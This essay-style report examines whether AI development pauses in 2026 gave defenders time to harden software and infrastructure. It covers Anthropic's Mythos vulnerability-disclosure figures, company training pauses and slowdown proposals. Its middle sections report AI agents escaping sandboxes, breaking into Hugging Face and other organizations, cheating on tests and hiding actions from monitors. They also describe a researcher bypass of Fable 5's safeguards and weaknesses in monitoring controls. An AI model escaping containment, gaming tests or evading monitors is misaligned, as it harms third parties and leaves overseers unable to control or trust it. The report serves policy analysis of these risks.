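The recombinant DNA pause went best. Its organizers named a task, matching precautions to risks, and NIH had a committee to write the rules and the money to enforce them. Researchers also knew what would allow them to resume. The 2014 pause had a clear task and named advisers, but no deadline for the government to decide. The 2025 order set a deadline, but the officials who missed it faced no consequences.

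It also mattered whether the people harmed by delay could do something about it. The biologists at Asilomar wanted to resume their research and could help write the rules that would allow it. The tuberculosis researchers of 2025 also wanted to resume their work, but they could only wait for officials who lost little from the delay. Owners of computers affected by Y2K could make the repairs and stood to suffer if they didn't.

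Writing rules is also much cheaper than building physical defenses. The central study of the 2014 pause cost about $1.1 million, while the Biden administration's pandemic plan would have cost $65.3 billion. A few dozen experts can write guidelines, and universities then pay most of the cost of following them. Replacing water utilities' control systems or stockpiling masks for every hospital takes money and workers in thousands of places. A pause in research may therefore be a good model for writing AI safety rules but a poor one for building defenses.

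Y2K is a better model for hardening than the research pauses, because the people involved did find the money and workers. But under a slowdown, AI companies would be like the biologists, with a strong reason to finish whatever would let them resume. Hospitals and water utilities would not have that incentive, because they would lose nothing if the slowdown continued. They would also lack the fixed deadline that Y2K had. Forecasters can only give a range of years for when attackers will have a dangerous AI capability, and a successful slowdown would make that range later.

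## Claude Mythos: what defenders did with early access in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave it to organizations that maintain important software through Project Glasswing. Partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). Anthropic warned that other companies would soon have similar models.

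Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a direct test of whether defenders use the time gained by holding AI back. It is also a fairly easy test, because many of the partners employ some of the world's best security engineers. The partners also had the dangerous model itself to work with, whereas defenders in a general slowdown would have only forecasts.

### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic released the next models of this class on June 9, 63 days after the announcement. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards that block most cybersecurity requests, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing partners. By convention, someone who finds a software flaw gives the maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. If a flaw was reported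 on the day Glasswing began, the maker would still have had 27 days to fix it when Fable 5 came out.

Fable 5's safeguards kept attackers from using most of its hacking ability, so defenders' head start did not end in June. Open-weight models are a greater concern because anyone can download and modify them, and their makers cannot take them back. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Counting from April 7, that gap would put a freely available equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. The older gap would have put it between October 2026 and February 2027.

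The hardest kinds of hacking may take longer to spread. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported, though it beat earlier open-weight models and did not refuse to help write exploits. Defenders therefore had at least nine weeks, and probably four months or more, before attackers could freely use a comparable model.

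### From a suspected flaw to a protected computer

Mythos Preview produces candidates, which may be crashes or only hypotheses about flaws. A security researcher has to reproduce each problem and judge how serious it is. Anthropic engaged six outside firms to do this for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Each confirmed flaw then goes in a private report to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. They write, test and release a patch, which everyone who uses the software then has to install.

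Mythos Preview found one such flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library in billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge a bank website's certificate and make a fake site look genuine. The maintainers have patched it, but a company that built wolfSSL into a product still has to release an update with the new version. The product's owner then has to install that update, the step that many computer owners missed before WannaCry.

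Attackers can also use a released patch to find the flaw it fixes. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic's security team reported in June that Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Delays in installing patches are therefore becoming more dangerous.

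### What Anthropic's dashboard shows

The fullest figures on open-source software come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), updated on November 2. The table compares them with the May 22 figures reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

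| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | Share of November candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 100% |
| Reviewed by outside firms | – | 6,376 | 16.8% |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 15.8% |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 13.4% |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 3,635 | 9.6% |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 1.7% |

Some maintainers ask for findings that no outside firm has checked, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) were sent without such a check. The dashboard does not measure whether fixes are installed.

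Maintainers had patched 12.4% of the flaws reported to them by November, up from 6.1% in May. But the number of unpatched reports roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over that period, Anthropic's models flagged about 91 candidate flaws a day, Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 21 a day, and maintainers released about three patches a day.

The 12.4% understates how well maintainers coped, because some of those reports were recent and some will turn out to be wrong. The older reports are a fairer test. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have resolved only 39% of those early reports in more than five months. That maximum would be higher if many of the early reports were duplicates, which Anthropic no longer counts.

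Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step", and the dashboard supports this for the early part of the process, since no one had yet reviewed five out of six candidates. Reporting was also slow. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out through them. Some of the rest were already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed flaws.

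### VulnCheck's count

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the same results "a staggering failure". VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its researcher Patrick Garrity has tracked Glasswing since April. He counted the entries in Anthropic's public ledger, which is more detailed than the dashboard. The ledger listed 7,349 of the 37,966 findings (19.4%) and marked 217 as fixed, or 0.6% of all findings and 3.0% of those listed. According to VulnCheck, the ledger had shown 27 fixes in June and 202 in September.

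These percentages make the program look worse than it was. Many candidates are untested guesses, so nobody should expect maintainers to fix all 37,966. The ledger cannot show fixes for findings it omits, and neither the ledger nor the dashboard counts repairs that Glasswing partners made to their own products. The two records also disagree. In September, Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202, and suspected careless record-keeping. Since then the ledger has gained only 15 fixes, a figure Garrity emphasizes, while the dashboard has gained 208.

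Garrity also points out that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, and takes this as a sign that other people found the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings. The 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for his worry about delay.

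His most useful criticism is that Claude rates flaws as more severe than maintainers do. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. Anthropic's own figures from May show a similar pattern. Outside reviewers, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62.4% of them. The backlog therefore contains far fewer dangerous flaws than reports.

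Garrity has also found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and knows of only two that attackers have used. He concludes that the danger was exaggerated. He may be right, but attacks would also be rare if the head start had worked and patches had arrived before attackers had similar models.

### Companies that repaired their own products

Glasswing partners did much better with their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches, and Microsoft said its patch releases would keep getting larger for some time.

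These examples come from Anthropic, which naturally chose good ones. It reported in May that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but it did not say how many they had fixed. Still, a larger patch release is direct evidence that flaws were fixed. Firefox can also update automatically, so its fixes reach users much more easily than fixes for devices containing wolfSSL.

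In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, say they think a few weeks' lead may have been enough for these defenders. That is plausible for a company that owns its code, employs people who know it and loses customers if the code fails. They do not expect a few weeks to be enough in biology, where vaccines, disease surveillance and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to prepare than a software patch.

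### What the reports cost maintainers

Open-source maintainers were busy before Mythos. The lead developer of curl, a program that moves data between computers, said security reports had doubled over the past year, according to the Atlantic Council. When Mythos Preview flagged five possible flaws in curl, the project concluded that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

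Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says the company will try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down so they could design patches. Other maintainers preferred to see all the findings at once. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

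In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's findings, without human review, to projects that ask for them. By then Anthropic had also sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted them, according to Infobae. The November dashboard counts only 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, so maintainers had received well over a thousand reports that are no longer counted.

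Early reviews of the scanner differ. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that professional security testers examined 97 high and critical findings from 48 projects and judged that 85 were ready to disclose, 11 were real but repeated known problems, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, said that AI reports had been "appalling" about 18 months earlier but that Anthropic's were as good as people's, and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify those right away.

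By contrast, VulnCheck found that curl had so far assessed 25 of 34 published scanner reports, confirming six as low-severity vulnerabilities and deciding that the other 19 (76%) were not vulnerabilities. Easy flaws are scarce in curl because researchers have been searching its code for years. A rejected report can still describe a real bug that is not a security problem, but someone at curl had to read all 25 reports to sort them.

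Anthropic says OSS Scanner is for teams that already keep up with serious reports and have time to investigate more. This condition is sensible, but it excludes the projects that most need help.

### Triage, translation and distribution

The day before Fable 5's release, AI and cybersecurity researchers Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon argued in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that managed access gives defenders a head start but does nothing by itself to make them use it. They compared managed access to China's zero-COVID policy. After the first lockdowns, people in China could travel freely within the country for about two years while the virus spread elsewhere. But Chinese vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones, and many elderly people had not taken them. When the policy ended, a wave of deaths followed.

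To avoid this, Ee and Kraprayoon want a government-backed effort modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped COVID-19 vaccines into production. It would begin by deciding which defenders to help first. They would give high priority to energy, water, transport and communications, and to software that many sectors share.

The next step is translation, which means turning a model into a tool that a particular organization can use. A hospital cannot let an AI system rewrite the software on its patient monitors without testing the changes first. Engineers have to adapt the tool to the hospital's equipment and try it on a copy of the network. The US health research agency ARPA-H is putting more than $40 million into a program that does this for hospitals. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest doing the same for water utilities, ports and electricity grids.

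Distribution means getting the tools to organizations that cannot install them alone. One proposal is to send engineers to work alongside staff at hospitals and utilities, perhaps through a national service program. Security companies have little reason to build products for these small and varied customers, and training enough specialists could take years.

The zero-COVID comparison fits hospitals and water utilities better than Mozilla, which used its time well. It also makes the end of the head start look too sudden, because models become available to attackers one at a time and open-weight models still lag on the hardest tasks. But the main claim holds up well against later figures. Anthropic shared more and more findings, and the number waiting for a patch kept growing.

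### Broader access and the June restrictions

OpenAI's trusted access program gives qualified defenders different levels of access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI wants to reach far more defenders than Glasswing did and calls its approach "controlled acceleration". Broader access brings in organizations that no company would think to invite, but it also gives impostors more chances to get in. Ee and Kraprayoon prefer OpenAI's willingness to include allied countries, but they think neither company has a plan for the organizations that need help most.

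Anthropic moved partway toward OpenAI's approach in August, when it let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5. Customers receive findings and suggested patches but cannot give the model their own instructions. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that this stops a user from asking for an exploit.

In June the US government had restricted both companies. An executive order on June 2 set up a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department's order to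 Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws without any trick. It later said that even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but anyone with access to those models could check that claim. The directive treated remote use of a model as an export, which Commerce had never done before, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One of Anthropic's customers sued.

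About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June, according to Fortune (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department allowed around 100 organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26. The same day, OpenAI limited its newest model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Separately, the White House had reportedly delayed giving Mythos to more companies, partly because computing power was short.

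The order was meant to keep a dangerous ability from foreign attackers, but it took Mythos 5 away from defenders three days after they received it. Defenders probably lost little, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and open-source maintainers already had more reports than they could handle. During those weeks Anthropic trained a new safeguard, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The safeguard made the model harder to misuse but did not help fix unpatched software.

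### Where the chain broke

Mythos drew plenty of attention, at least among the people who build AI and software. It alarmed banks, the White House and the largest technology companies before anyone had used it in a disaster. Attention is the first link in the five-link chain, and apart from the year 2000 repairs, it has rarely come without a salient crisis.

The funding is harder to judge, because maintainers could not use much of it to hire anyone. In August Anthropic committed $35 million in model credits to open-source security. TNW wrote that "credits are not maintainers." The credits can pay for scanning and drafting patches, but they do not add people to a project run by one tired volunteer. Anthropic also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort through reports. The June executive order provided for a government clearinghouse for software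 flaws, but it followed deep staff cuts at CISA in 2025.

Businesses repairing their own code with a weaker, publicly available model patched flaws much faster. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100, or about 100 a day, compared with about three a day among the open-source projects. The figure comes from Anthropic, and those flaws may have been easier to fix. But Anthropic argues convincingly that businesses were faster because they can tell their engineers to fix their code, whereas an open-source patch usually has to wait for a volunteer. If so, early access to the strongest model mattered less than having staff whose job was to fix the flaws a model found.

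Maintainers can also reduce the number of repairs they need. In an October study of 25 open-source projects, Anthropic argued that hunting for flaws one at a time would never make software secure, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. Anthropic recommended closing off code that strangers have no reason to reach, which protects against undiscovered flaws as well as known ones. OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, has since put about 20% of its code out of reach of anyone who has not logged in. Changes like this take skilled work once, and maintainers then don't have to treat every later flaw in that code as an emergency.

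Spending on open-source software did not build enough capacity to handle what the model found. Anthropic had paid for the model, the scanning and six firms of reviewers, but neither the reviewers nor the maintainers could keep up. Large software companies could because they already had the engineers. Hospitals and water utilities mostly have to wait for others to make fixes before installing them, and neither Anthropic's dashboard nor VulnCheck's count records whether they did.

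## The AI pauses and pacing proposals of 2026: what the time was for

In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos so that software defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar. In July, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic began pausing parts of their work because their own models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, and the companies wanted to keep that from happening again.

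### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Each AI agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents found flaws in a software service that the sandboxes shared, and used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly looking for ways to cheat on the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Older models would stop when they hit a restriction, but OpenAI had found that a newer model that could work on a task for long periods often kept trying to get around it.

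OpenAI had early warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know the board existed. On July 20, the company connected its agents to the break-in, and it said so publicly the next day. It called the incident a "warning shot".

Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so the incident was minor compared with SARS or WannaCry. It still became a salient crisis for the AI industry, partly because more cases followed. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organizations, Meta reported a break-in by its Muse model on August 5, and Google reported on September 18 that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

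### What the companies paused

AI companies first pretrain a model on a huge body of data. Later they use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards good results. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during an RL run that helped produce the model behind the incident. Most of the pauses applied to RL.

| Company and start | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for resuming |
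|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models running code or using internet-capable tools in research clusters | Hugging Face incident | Varied; many workloads still paused on August 18 | Each workload meets new security requirements |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and riskier RL environments for unreleased models | Break-ins by Claude | Several weeks, longer for some environments | Manual review or better monitoring |
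| OpenAI, summer | RL on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face incident and the hacking ability of a coming model, Astra | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned RL run | Same | Until August 28 | Evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September | RL and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Security tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown |
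| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, to January | Enough progress on security and safety |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date for the largest run. None of these pauses stopped all work at a company. OpenAI confirmed that the two-week RL pause did not halt all research, and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the current delay.

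OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the work its engineers did over the summer. They isolated experiments more strongly from one another, cut more of them off from the internet and removed shared services that agents might exploit. They also extended a monitoring system that looks for signs of trouble inside a model as it runs and pages staff when it finds a serious problem. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should stop the activity. OpenAI said the cost was great but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the activity being monitored. That cost is ongoing, like base funding, so the protection will last only as long as OpenAI keeps paying for it.

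The summer's work left some escape routes open. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, 11 days after it stopped, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The company said it found no escape route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

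Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

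Anthropic used its summer pauses to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Its models, too, had acted without being noticed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges the three break-ins and a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a British government test. By the end of August the company had resumed most reinforcement learning, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. It added a test that gives the model a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether it looks for a forbidden one.

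Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had security targets to meet. This shift from building products to building defenses looks like what supporters of a slowdown hope for, but the summer pauses cannot have been its only cause. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the move to April, more than three months before Anthropic disclosed any break-in.

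The delay Anthropic announced on November 30 is the longest so far, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. It has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters to stop hackers from stealing its models. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied in January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

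Companies also held back finished models. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September after its researchers raised safety concerns. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's November measures included a pause in the general release of new advanced models, though the company had kept updating Mythos and Fable in the preceding months.

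### Who has to be ready

All six conditions for resuming concern the company's own models and computers. Helen Toner, who proposed the adaptation buffer, welcomed OpenAI's August pause. She argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A pause of this kind ends when the AI company is ready, even if a hospital with ten-year-old software is no better protected by then.

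That is a sensible way to run a pause meant to stop a company's own agents from escaping. Like the biologists at Asilomar, OpenAI's engineers had a reason to finish the work, because they wanted to train Astra and had to secure their sandboxes first. They could start the same day because they controlled the sandboxes.

However, the companies also have to keep their safety staff. Axios also reported in August that OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and two other senior safety figures. CDC and CISA kept most of their money in 2025 but lost much of their staff. A company that moves engineers to safety work while its safety leaders leave may have a similar problem.

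### What the time is for

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in July. More than 1,300 people at frontier AI companies signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI research, in which AI systems help develop better ones (Pluralsight's *What's missing from Pacing the Frontier, the open letter about AI development* (2026)). *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the letter as a call to prepare for pacing without specifying when to begin. He writes that the Hugging Face incident then left many people far more alarmed.

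In September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents might have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

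He also explains that a pause made little sense to him in 2023 because he had no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if a slowdown gave them even a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment.

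Amodei would use the time mainly for alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the benefits he expects from pacing as better "operational excellence", alignment, interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and more time for testing. AI companies and their evaluators would do this work. Amodei adds that society needs time to deliberate about how people use AI, but deliberating would not build defenses, such as by replacing a water utility's control system or paying for disease surveillance.

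Amodei does worry about misuse, and names cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the main risks, but his remedy works mostly through safeguards on the models. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for an attack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. That is true of Anthropic's models, but safeguards won't hold on open-weight models, which are only months behind in hacking. Hospitals and utilities need their own defenses against attacks that use those models. The botnet he describes also has to be stopped at the target, since a swarm cannot easily hijack a patched computer.

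Amodei still rejects a full pause as both infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a law that would require several things of companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and audit companies, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
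- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before the company could use it to improve its successors.
- Officials could stop training or deployment if safety and security had not kept up with a model's capabilities.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that states could go further in most areas and that companies that followed the law would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version of the waiting period. During those two weeks, it may use the new model for security and safety research if it judges that safe, and human researchers get time to learn how the model behaves.

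These principles would make companies more careful and might give outsiders more warning of dangerous capabilities, but they don't require anyone to strengthen other defenses. A regulator could add such a requirement, for example by tying the length of a waiting period to whether software makers had fixed the flaws a new model found. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period, so his proposal could accommodate this rule.

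### The critics

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then use the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent system. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, which is why he wants a deal. If China refused, he would have companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

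Lifland would also use the time mainly for alignment, but his longer slowdown would suit building defenses far better than Amodei's year or two. The Biden administration's pandemic plan needed seven to ten years, which only a slowdown on Lifland's scale would have covered.

A few hours after Amodei published the sequel, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

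Other critics distrust the companies proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf does not think AI companies should regulate themselves. Amodei now says much the same, and wants a law. Some evidence already supports Karpf's view. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-like access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that evaluators have been let in but have not received the full access promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

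### How much time a pause gives everyone else

Lifland's group estimates that the six weeks Anthropic has added before pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they think this figure is slightly too low. Research continues during those weeks, so Anthropic can start pretraining with better methods, and other companies keep working.

Waiting periods cause longer delays in the group's model, because each new AI system helps build the next and the delays accumulate. Requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days after each improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, applied throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The group stresses that these estimates are very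 uncertain. They also cover only AI research and white-collar work, and the delay in a hacking or biological capability could differ.

Amodei reasonably argues that six weeks is a long time for a company. The leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models trail American ones by about six to 12 months. A six-week delay can therefore erase a large part of Anthropic's lead and still hardly change when the capability arrives.

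In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Hardening depends on slow institutions like these. A security team can fix a sandbox in 11 days, but after WannaCry the NHS in England needed years to extend its rules beyond its own computers.

### Defenses that outsiders could use

The pauses did give other people some protection. During its September tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool built into much of the software that runs websites. The flaw could have let an attacker run code on other people's computers. Brotli's maintainers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about the flaw. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized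 activity linked to its agents.

Anthropic's latest work focuses more on protecting itself. The 18,000 problems it fixed were in its own systems, while open-source maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws its models found in their software by early November. The two totals count different things, and many of the internal problems may have been minor. But one would expect such a gap if companies mainly protect themselves. Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own code. That may make Anthropic safer, but repairing a shared program would have protected all its users.

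Other software makers were fixing more flaws in the same months. Microsoft patched a record 570 in July, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, according to Schneier (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and about 100 other organizations warned in an open letter that the time to patch flaws was shrinking. None of this work depended on a training pause. The six pauses also didn't include any project to stockpile masks, develop vaccines or watch for new diseases.

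### Governments

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September plan within two days. President Trump rejected it almost as quickly, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI industry and keep China out of global decisions about the technology (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Chinese readers had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei wanted to tighten limits on chip exports to China while asking for its cooperation.

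On September 29, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei says it encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomed that month's agreement between the United States and China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help both governments respond to a runaway agent if the people who answer it can stop it.

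Neither agreement pays for equipment or staff at a hospital, utility or health department. ARPA-H's hospital program, which began before the Hugging Face incident, is still the closest thing to public funding for defenses against AI. Steptoe's summary of September's stopgap budget lists nothing for cyber or biological defense. The incident drew attention, and companies spent money on themselves, but legislators had not reached the second link in the five-link chain.

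### Still in the panic phase

All but one of the pauses came within about two months of the incident, while companies were still disclosing new break-ins. The pauses show that a vivid scare can make AI companies stop and spend money. Hospitals and towns also spent more after their own breaches, and how that spending changed later depended on who had a reason to keep paying.

Anthropic's November delay is slightly better evidence, because it came four months after the Hugging Face incident and Amodei said that nothing new had caused it. It was also costly. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, raising about $81 billion, and its market value had fallen from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion by the time Amodei announced the delay. But four months is a short time, and the break-ins were still in the news. In January Anthropic has to judge whether its security is good enough to begin pretraining,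 and its new shareholders would like it to start.

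## Does added time become added defense?

Most of the 2026 pauses ended once AI companies had secured their own systems. A longer slowdown would also give hospitals, utilities and health agencies extra years to build defenses. The value of those years depends on how much defenders spend and how quickly their defenses wear out. A simple model shows how spending and wear interact. The model and all its numbers were invented for this report.

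### Defenses that wear out

Let D be the level of defense in arbitrary units, I the amount defenders invest each year, and δ the share of existing defenses that decays each year, as masks expire, trained staff leave and software goes out of date. Defense then changes at the rate

dD/dt = I − δD

and, starting from a level D₀, after t years it reaches

D(t) = I/δ + (D₀ − I/δ) × e^(−δt)

Suppose yearly investment I is 1 and the decay rate δ is 0.2, which is about right for a stockpile of masks that last five years. Defense settles at 1/0.2, or 5, because at that level each year's spending only replaces the fifth that decays. A year's delay then adds no defense, even though defenders keep working and spending money.

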